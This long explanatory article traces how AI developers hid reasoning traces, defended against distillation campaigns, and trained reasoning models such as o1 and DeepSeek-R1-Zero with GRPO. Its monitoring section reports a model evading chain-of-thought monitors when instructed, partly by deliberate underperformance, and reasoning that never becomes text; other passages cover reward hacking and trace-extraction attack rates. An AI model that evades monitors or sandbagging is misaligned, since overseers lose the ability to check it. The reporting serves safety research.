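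Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, at first showed its model's raw reasoning. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the reasoning visible on 24 February 2025, saying that this would help users trust and check the model's answers and help researchers study the model. Anthropic had not applied Claude's usual character training to the reasoning, so users might find it colder and less polished than the answers. OpenAI had predicted that showing raw reasoning without trying to make it presentable would be unstable. Anthropic called the visible reasoning a research preview, and warned that it might not reflect the model's actual reasoning and that malicious users might learn from it how to get around safeguards.

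Anthropic showed full chains of thought for three months. With Claude 4, on 22 May 2025, it began using a smaller model to summarise the long ones. It estimated that only about 5% of chains were long enough to need this. Developers who wanted the raw text of every chain had to contact the sales team. API customers paid for the full chain, even when they saw only a summary.

Google also hid its models' raw reasoning, though not at first. Its first reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash released in December 2024, showed raw reasoning in AI Studio, its website for developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same in March 2025. In May 2025 Google replaced the traces with summaries. Developers protested on its forum that they had used the traces to find faults in their prompts and now had to guess.

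By the middle of 2025, the three leading American developers had therefore adopted much the same practice, though they had started with different ones. A year later, irthomasthomas wrote that all American models hid their reasoning, which was a fair description of the strongest commercial models but not of gpt-oss. The dependable way to see a full trace was to run an open-weight model, and most of the good ones were Chinese.

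### The tightening of 2026

In 2026 American developers began treating reasoning traces almost as a security asset. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a February brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described traces as a prime target for companies that copy models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning traces.

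OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the US government for help, and officials threatened Chinese companies with sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that there was also a technical solution. On 8 September three US security agencies issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation a "critical core" of how those companies develop models, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

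OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, one of three announcements that autumn, was published on 30 September. It describes an attempt, beginning in the first week of July, to extract what the company now calls protected reasoning. The operators did not break into a database or reach other users' stored conversations. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. The attribution to Moonshot is OpenAI's own assessment. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, notes that the accusation came as competition between Washington and Beijing over AI was growing.

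Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cited early evidence suggesting that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. The reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure is encouraging but hard to verify, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it has detected. The measured amount would also fall if distillers found methods that were harder to detect.

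Anthropic also measured how much reasoning traces help someone trying to copy a model, according to 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. One student model, trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Another, trained on summarised traces, solved 71.8%. Withholding the exact text therefore raised the failure rate by over 40%, from 19.6% to 28.2%, but still left the copier with a capable model. 许 does not give the student's score before either kind of training, so we can't calculate how much of the total benefit came from the traces.

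OpenAI reported a similar comparison on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O’Shei, students that learned from exact traces did better on programming and defensive security tasks than students that learned from summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief. A campaign of 16,000 requests would yield about 8,600 traces at 54.0% and about 32 at 0.2%. Real attackers will change their approach once the old one stops working, so the protection is probably weaker in practice than in the tests.

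Both companies now present these measures mainly as safety work. They argue that a copied model acquires dangerous abilities, such as in hacking or biology, without the original developer's safeguards. Anthropic cites the Chinese company Zhipu, which it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. The argument has merit, and the student experiments support the part about traces. It also fits the companies' commercial interest in not being copied, which OpenAI called "competitive advantage" in 2024.

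According to 许, Anthropic said the measures had meant turning away a meaningful amount of revenue, covering trillions of tokens, because distillers are paying customers. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. The measures also affected honest customers. Some developers had to update their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests.

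### How much monitoring is still worth

In July 2025, Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It called the readable chain of thought an opportunity for safety that might not last. It described monitoring as imperfect, since some misbehavior would always escape it, but promising enough for developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect it.

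They were optimistic largely because, on a hard enough problem, a transformer has to put part of its working into the text, where a monitor can read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) mentions two dangers to this kind of monitoring: changes to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and new designs in which models reason in internal vectors instead of words.

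For a while the measurements were reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), using tests designed for the purpose, again found that monitoring the chain could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A later OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, found that models had difficulty controlling their reasoning text even when told to, which makes it unlikely that they could do it well in secret.

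eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had found the model substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, for example by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of the model that the evasion appeared mostly in tasks that needed little reasoning, that there was no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and that in alignment tests overall it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. The results show that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, but they are not evidence that it does so of its own accord.

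Another change may matter more in the long run. Fortune (2026) reported, following the technology news site The Information, that Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, which lets the model send its internal vectors through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. This saves computing power, but it also means that part of the reasoning never becomes text. That somewhat weakens the argument from necessity, because the model can take more steps before it has to write anything down.

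Pachocki's essay came out three days after the Fortune article. He called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and reported that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line it had drawn around the chain of thought. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable when they write no chain of thought. He did not list the architecture among the causes.

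Hiding the traces from users was a defence against commercial pressure to tidy up the text, and it may have worked. It does not address the difficulties Pachocki lists, which come from how developers now use and train their models. Distillation, which he ranked second, is the reason for hiding traces that has become more important since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic devoted their announcements that autumn to it.

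Pachocki still thinks the problems may be solvable. One approach he favours is to combine reading chains of thought with monitors trained on a network's internal activity. Such a monitor could detect reasoning that never appears in the text, but running it requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed model would depend on the developer for that too.

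## What outsiders guessed before a method was published

From November 2023 to January 2025, researchers outside OpenAI had to infer its method from leaks, older papers and a few sentences in the o1 announcement. Many expected it to combine a trained model that scores each step of reasoning with a search program that explores branching solutions. The method DeepSeek published in January 2025 was simpler than most of their proposals.

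### Q*, Strawberry and the older papers

The first public clue came just after Sam Altman's four-day removal as OpenAI's chief executive. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a letter in which several staff researchers warned the board of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to a project called Q*, which it said OpenAI had acknowledged in a message to staff. An unnamed source said a new model, given vast computing resources, had solved certain math problems at the level of grade-school students.

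The letter is the least well-supported part of the Q* story. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Reuters had not seen it and that, according to a source of The Verge, the board never received it. Google's PaLM, using majority voting, had already solved about three-quarters of a set of grade-school problems in 2022, so if Q* excited researchers, the reason was probably how the model had learned rather than the mathematics itself. The Decoder also relayed a report that OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and computation for each answer, a description that fits o1 better than anything in the Q* story does.

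In "The Q* hypothesis", an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2023) interpreted the name Q* as a combination of Q-values, which estimate future reward in reinforcement learning, and A*, a classic search algorithm. He guessed that OpenAI prompted a model to produce a tree of reasoning steps, scored every step with a process reward model, and then ran reinforcement learning on the stored results. He suggested that OpenAI used the "vast computing resources" to have AI models label the steps instead of people.

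*Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI had published six months earlier, made this a reasonable guess. Lightman and colleagues had shown that a process reward model picked correct solutions more often than an outcome reward model. They also found that labelling was more effective when they chose which solutions to label, and they released the labels. Lightman later worked on o1. But the team had left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so the paper showed only that OpenAI had a step-by-step reward available, not that it trained a reasoning model with one.

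In July 2024, Reuters reported the name Strawberry, which added little technical information. Lambert later conjectured that Q* was the original method, which used some kind of tree search to find good reasoning, and that Strawberry was a model trained with it.

A simpler precedent had been public since 2022. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, showed how a model could learn from its own successful reasoning:

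1. Show the model about ten worked examples and ask it to reason through each training problem.
2. Keep the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep that reasoning if it ends correctly, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, use the new model for the next round of attempts, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

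Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from problems it cannot solve. Trained with the loop, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size (73.0%). After 16 rounds, it scored 89.5% on adding numbers of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without reasoning.

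STaR uses only fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The direction in which such training moves the model's parameters is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r_i,\hat y_i)\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

Here the model is given problem *x* and generates reasoning *r̂* and an answer *ŷ*. The indicator is 1 if the answer matches the correct one, *y*, and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts add nothing to the sum, just as STaR's filter removes them from the training set. Like any outcome reward, the filter would accept the faulty list of primes that happens to add up to 77.

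### Four candidate mechanisms

In autumn 2024 Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University collected the possibilities in a tutorial, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. They drew on published research, talks with experts and social-media rumors, and examined OpenAI's announcement almost word by word. They took "reinforcement learning" to mean that o1 had trained on problems with checkable answers, "chain of thought" to mean that the extra computation at answer time went into the text itself, and "data-efficient" to mean that the set of problems was limited. They also assumed that the finished product was a single model that had learned its behaviors without following expert examples. This left four possibilities, which they called "suspects".

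In **guess and check**, the model writes many chains of thought for each problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful chains more probable. STaR is one version. The developer has to train only the model, which then writes one chain per user question, although a separate verifier could also choose among several answers. The method is simple, has worked in experiments, and fits OpenAI's sentence about reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. OpenAI's statement that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" was harder to explain, because Rush and Ritter knew of no evidence that guess and check teaches correction or planning. They also considered it a wasteful way to search, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts must write 1,000 chains, on average, to get one it can learn from.

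With **process rewards**, the developer also trains a model to score unfinished chains and uses the scores to steer the writing towards promising steps. A program can produce the training scores without human labellers by having the reasoning model complete an unfinished chain, say, eight times and counting the correct endings. If six are correct, the chain so far is worth 0.75. The reward model learns to predict these values, so it can be used at answer time, when the correct answer isn't known. It can run separately or, if it is itself a language model, write its assessments into the chain.

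One trace in OpenAI's announcement looks like that. While weighing an answer option, o1 wrote "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." The sentence about recognising mistakes also supports the guess that OpenAI used process rewards. But a model could pick up the same habit from outcome rewards, and Rush and Ritter did not know whether step scores would be enough to produce planning. They also thought it would be difficult to merge the writer and the judge into a single chain.

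**Search in the manner of AlphaZero.** DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, searching for good moves and training on the results. For a language model, a move would be a step of reasoning. Monte Carlo tree search repeats a cycle: it follows the most promising branch to its end, adds a few possible next steps, completes a solution from one of them, and records the result for every step on the path. A common rule for choosing a branch gives each step the score

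$$\frac{w}{N} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of times the search has tried the step, *w* is how many of those tries succeeded, *N*<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to the step before it, and α sets the appetite for exploration. Suppose one step has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and another in 1 of 2, after 12 visits to their parent. With α = 1 they score about 1.10 and 1.61, so the search explores the less tested step next, despite its lower success rate.

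Training on the results improves both the model and the guide that scores its steps. At answer time, the developer can run the search again or let the model answer alone. OpenAI's statement that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning fits this candidate, since a larger search is an obvious way to use more training compute. The career of Noam Brown, who had built a superhuman poker program and regretted not having realised sooner how much search would help, fits it too. But language offers almost unlimited moves, and keeping many unfinished solutions open takes a lot of compute. An OpenAI representative had also told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", which counted against this candidate.

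**Learning to correct.** Developers take a failed chain of thought, search for a correction that works, and train the model on the whole text, including the error. In a variant called Stream of Search, the training text is a complete tree search, including its dead ends, written as one continuous text. The finished model needs no search program because it has learned to backtrack within a single chain. OpenAI's sentence about correcting mistakes fits this candidate best. But the model may learn to ignore the planted error and copy only the good ending, or the errors in the examples may not resemble its own. Rush and Ritter found little experimental evidence for the method. Brown recalled that backtracking appeared when the team let the model think for longer, which suggests that OpenAI did not need specially built examples of it.

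The tutorial also quotes an OpenAI video in which a researcher says that a model trained by reinforcement learning to refine its own chains did even better than one trained on chains written by people. This makes heavy reliance on human-written reasoning unlikely, but it is compatible with all four candidates.

### Lambert's change of mind

In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published by Interconnects in September 2024, Lambert guessed that o1 combined process rewards with search. He proposed that OpenAI scored each step during training, and that when answering, o1 wrote several candidates for each step, rated them and continued from the best. In his account, ordinary users would get a fixed number of candidates, while OpenAI could raise the number for its tests.

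His main evidence was the plot of accuracy against test-time compute. He reasoned that OpenAI must have had a way to control the amount of computation to draw it, and that varying the number of branches was a natural way to do so. He also doubted that o1 was larger than GPT-4o, so he took its high price as a sign of hidden parallel work, though it could equally have reflected a high profit margin. Finally, he believed that a model that writes straight through without branching rarely recovers from an error unless something grades its steps.

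Lambert saw problems with his theory at the time. OpenAI insisted that o1 was one model, and charging by the token would be awkward if the number of calls to a judge varied from step to step. A model that only generates text from start to finish is also easier to run for millions of users.

After watching Rush's lecture, Lambert argued the opposite case. His Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from early December 2024, asks how OpenAI could have built o1 without step rewards in training or search at answer time. His new explanation of the plot did not require a setting that controls answer length. OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each problem, grouped them by length, and plotted each group's accuracy. This works only if each problem yields enough answers of different lengths. Otherwise, the groups of longest answers would come mostly from the hardest problems,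 which would distort the curve.

He now expected most of o1's training problems to have checkable answers. He answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI used Monte Carlo tree search in training. Reinforcement learning already searches in the sense that the model tries different chains of thought and training reinforces those that succeed.

His new account still included some extra components. He thought another language model might read a failed chain, find where it went wrong and write a next step from which o1 could continue. He also allowed that process rewards could have helped create early training examples, although he did not expect them to scale.

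Part of the evidence for Lambert's new view came from Tülu 3, an open recipe he had helped develop, which was published in November. Its last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trained on outcomes alone. Tülu 3 was a general assistant, not an attempt to copy o1, but when the team ran this stage well past the useful point, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

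Lambert did not say how often this happened or whether the checks caught any errors. Still, a form of self-checking had appeared in training that rewarded only final answers, which was an early answer to the main objection to guess and check. The training method was public two months before R1.

### The Fudan roadmap

Later in December, a team mainly from Fudan University in Shanghai published a much more elaborate reconstruction, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). It divided the path to o1 into four parts: preparing the model, designing the reward, searching for good solutions and learning from them.

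Some outsiders guessed that o1 had first learned by imitation and then, when that stopped helping, by a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses failed attempts. They expected process rewards for mathematics and code. They thought training probably used either tree search or the simpler method of sampling many solutions and keeping the best, because o1's chains of thought are so long that sampling without either method might rarely find a good one.

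Some outsiders guessed that o1 did not use tree search when answering. The published traces looked to them like one attempt that the model kept revising, and branching would take a lot of computation with such long chains. Searching extensively for answers that a learned judge scores highly can also lower accuracy, because the search finds wrong answers with high scores. OpenAI's chart showed accuracy still rising as o1 used more computation to answer, so they concluded that o1 relied mainly on self-evaluation and spent the extra computation on longer chains.

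By December, therefore, Lambert and Zeng's team largely agreed about what happened when a user asked o1 a question, and both called trial and error in training a kind of search. They disagreed about whether training needed a procedure for scoring and selecting steps or scoring final answers was enough.

The Fudan team also compared ten open projects inspired by o1. Two only prompted an existing model to reflect. Three used process reward models, and four ran Monte Carlo tree search at answer time. None combined an outcome reward, a standard policy-gradient algorithm (the family that includes GRPO) and a single chain of thought at answer time. DeepSeek published a method close to that combination a month later.

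### Early attempts to match o1

The most candid of these projects was *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They started work when o1 appeared in September and published their first report in October. They studied the eight reasoning traces in OpenAI's announcement and found that harder problems had longer traces and that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where o1 reconsidered.

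The team tried to generate similar text. It built trees of solution steps, used a process reward model to judge the steps, and joined wrong branches and their corrections into long texts that ended in the right answer. It then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 327 of these examples. The team called this "journey learning" and compared it with fine-tuning on direct solutions, using two starting models. Journey learning scored 8.4 and 8.0 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

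The gain suggests that a model can learn more from examples of error and recovery than from clean solutions, but it provides little evidence about o1. Qin and colleagues still called journey learning the most crucial component of o1's technology that they had "successfully decoded", though they admitted elsewhere that they lacked the evidence to verify their account of how o1's long thoughts worked.

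In November the project changed course. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on the output of OpenAI's models was a cheaper and more reliable way to get long reasoning than tree search. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning traces, so the team prompted o1-mini to expand its summaries into long chains of reasoning. The team then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of these examples.

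The new model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME exams, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. Huang and colleagues presented this as beating o1-preview, but a one-problem lead could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI's figure for o1-preview, 44.6%, corresponds to slightly more than 13 problems. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that the student had not beaten its teacher, since o1-mini was also better than o1-preview at these problems. The two parts of the project don't show how much better distillation worked than journey learning, because the second part used a model ten times as large and far more examples. They do show that hiding the traces gave OpenAI only partial protection from distillation.

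Huang and colleagues warned that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher, and that researchers who rely on distillation may stop learning how to develop their own methods. They suspected that other groups were distilling o1 without saying so. To encourage openness, they scored seven o1 projects for transparency out of 100, giving their own two reports 76 and 79. However, they said in a footnote to the second report that, because of OpenAI's terms of use, they would not fully disclose the distillation work.

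Under the same scoring, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, released that month, received 20 points, with none of the 33 available for describing its method. Alibaba had not published its techniques for QwQ-32B-Preview, a downloadable model from late November, either, so Zeng and colleagues left both models out of their comparison. The two previews showed that companies other than OpenAI could train models to write long, self-correcting chains within three months of o1-preview, but not how. Other researchers could also train models on the previews' outputs. A project called Slow Thinking with LLMs fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples from both and, according to Zeng and colleagues, saw substantial gains on hard reasoning tasks.

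### How the guesses fared

Most of the evidence for judging these guesses comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 and later statements by OpenAI staff. The R1 report says that DeepSeek tried both process rewards and tree search without success.

| Guess | Later published evidence |
|---|---|
| Guess and check on problems with checkable answers | Strongly favoured. R1 learned from final answers, though its algorithm also uses failed attempts, which STaR discards |
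| Process rewards as the main training signal | Disfavoured. DeepSeek's trial failed, and Pachocki says OpenAI optimises outcomes without supervising the reasoning |
| Tree search during training | Disfavoured. R1 did without it |
| Branching search for every user's question | Disfavoured. R1 writes one chain. The selection procedures OpenAI described for exams and contests chose among complete answers |
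| Specially built examples of correction | Probably unnecessary. Self-checking appeared without them in Tülu 3 and, by Brown's account, in o1 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning (Fudan) | Favoured for R1. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 began this way |

Researchers are still studying process rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) says they help a model learn which steps deserved the reward, but warns against using them as the main reward because a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that a process reward model only predicts whether a step is right, so it brings back the gaming that fixed checks on final answers had removed.

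This evidence doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1. R1 shows that a simple recipe was sufficient, but OpenAI may have used a different one. DeepSeek's failures with other methods may partly reflect how DeepSeek implemented them. OpenAI had process reward models more than a year before o1 and could have used them to select early examples, as Lambert suggested, without rewarding o1's individual steps in the main stage of training.

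## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a product, along with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experiment behind it. To train R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format. This is closest to guess and check among the methods that outsiders had proposed for o1.

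DeepSeek first described the experiment in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature that September. Its supplement describes the training problems and several failures, which the preprint had covered only briefly or omitted. DeepSeek revised the preprint along the same lines in January 2026.

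### The base model and the prompt

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because each token passes through just a few of its many specialised subnetworks.

The usual next step would have been to fine-tune this model on worked examples. Guo and colleagues skipped it because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They also argue in the supplement that people's written solutions often omit checking and second thoughts, so a model that imitates them has little chance to learn either.

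Because the model had not been fine-tuned to answer questions, DeepSeek needed a prompt that made an answer the natural continuation. Its template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it through before answering, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. DeepSeek inserted each training question into the template and had the model continue the text. It left out instructions to check the work or use any particular strategy, so that it could see which habits the training itself would produce.

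The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and DeepSeek scored them using fixed rules. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each updating the model's parameters once.

DeepSeek described this as learning "without any supervised data", which is true only of the reasoning. Somebody had to write or collect a reference answer or a set of tests for every training question.

### How the rules check an answer

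R1-Zero's reward is the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The format reward depends on whether the model put its reasoning between the tags. DeepSeek calls both "rule-based" rewards. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that other researchers call them verifiable rewards.

The preprint gave so little detail about the training questions that *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, describes them only as reasoning data "from unknown sources". The supplement later gave the approximate numbers and types of questions, but not the questions themselves.

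| Subject | Questions | Kind of question | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exams and contests, up to international olympiads | Compare the final number, expression or equation with the stored answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Programming contests and real bugs from GitHub | Run the program against tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple choice, with four to eight options | Compare the chosen option with the stored one |
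| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers, ciphers, deduction and number puzzles | Compare the chosen option or number with the stored one |

(The figure for code is uncertain. The supplement's table gives 17,000 in total, but its text gives 17,000 contest problems and another 8,000 bugs.)

For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The answer earned 1 if it matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. For contest programs, hidden tests checked both correctness and speed. A bug fix had to pass every unit test that came with the code.

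The multiple-choice check is the weakest of these because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a worthless chain of thought often earns the full reward. Lucky guesses add noise, but they do not favour any particular way of reasoning, and the undeserved rewards and penalties should roughly cancel out over many attempts.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. A proof consists of reasoning, with no separate final answer to compare with a stored one. The training therefore rewarded the model only for finding results, not for justifying them.

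DeepSeek decided not to use a trained reward model for R1-Zero, although one could have scored proofs, essays and many other kinds of answers. The model being trained might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to keep up would take more compute and complicate the process. In an example in the supplement, DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, and over several hundred training steps the reward kept rising while the model's score on programming problems from Codeforces fell.

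DeepSeek had further objections to process reward models. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define, and its correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. DeepSeek did find these models good at ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had in 2023, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

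### Where GRPO came from

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an existing algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), but changed nearly everything else about the training setup. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced GRPO almost a year before R1-Zero's release, to train a small mathematics model. DeepSeek then used it for its general models V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

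| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on worked mathematics | 671 billion parameters, base model |
| Reward | Trained reward model | Fixed rules |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest attempt allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Weight of the penalty for drifting, β | 0.04 | 0.001 |

In DeepSeekMath, GRPO raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. The 1,024-token limit left no room for the long, self-correcting chains of reasoning that later made R1-Zero famous.

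### The objective

GRPO adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\quad\text{and}\quad A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

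Here *q* is a question from the training set, and *o*₁ to *o*<sub>G</sub> are the *G* attempts at it. The model before the current updates, π<sub>old</sub>, wrote the attempts, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the version being trained. 𝔼 is the average over questions and groups of attempts. The advantage, *A*<sub>i</sub>, is the attempt's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It determines whether training pushes the attempt's probability up or down, and how strongly.

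The ratio ρ<sub>i</sub>, the clip function and the last term, 𝔻<sub>KL</sub>, all limit the size of the change. They are easier to follow with actual values for the advantages.

### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose the model tries four times to add the primes below 20 and answers 77, 78, 75 and 58. Only 77 is correct, so the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

1. The mean reward is 1/4, or 0.25.
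2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct attempt and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
3. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
4. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

The four advantages add up to zero. Every token in the correct attempt, including those in any clumsy or mistaken steps, gets the same +1.73 because the algorithm cannot identify which steps helped.

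If *p* is the share of correct attempts in a group, each correct attempt has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*). A single success among 16 attempts therefore gets +3.87, while each of 15 successes gets only +0.26. A single failure among 16 gets −3.87, so rare successes and rare failures have the strongest effect.

Now suppose all four attempts end in 77. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every numerator is 0. The numerators are also 0 if all four attempts are wrong. In both cases the standard deviation is 0 too, so the formula gives 0/0, which programs avoid by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing about the problem from the group. Some later recipes, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

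The base model's success rate determines how often a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain both about 81% of the time. At a 1% success rate, this falls to about 15%, and for a problem the model never solves it is zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base averaged 15.6% on the 2024 AIME exams before reinforcement learning, so it had some successes to learn from even on difficult mathematics.

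The format reward usually cancels out. If all four attempts use the tags, each reward and the mean rise by 1, so the advantages stay the same. But suppose only the correct attempt leaves the tags out, and the checker can still read its answer. It scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for format, while each wrong attempt scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for format. All four rewards are then equal, so the model learns nothing from the correct attempt. This can matter early in training, before the model uses the tags reliably.

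In R1-Zero's training, fixed rules scored each attempt, and the group of attempts supplied only the average score for comparison. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) described GRPO as a technique in which the model scores its own attempts using estimates, which is misleading for R1-Zero.

### Limits on each update

Sampling attempts from a model this large takes a lot of compute, so developers like to make several updates from the same batch. But after the first update, the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and large changes become risky. The ratio ρ<sub>i</sub> measures how much the probability of an attempt has changed since it was sampled. It starts at 1, and a value of 1.5 means the attempt has become 50% more probable.

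Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1. It comes from proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, an older algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI for simulated robots and video games. They suggested ε = 0.2, which confines the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. With the advantages from the primes problem, this gives:

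| Attempt | Ratio | Value in the objective | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (+1.73) | 1.5 | min(2.60, 2.08) = 2.08 | Nothing, since the clipped value no longer rises with the ratio |
| Correct (+1.73) | 0.5 | min(0.87, 1.39) = 0.87 | Makes the attempt more probable |
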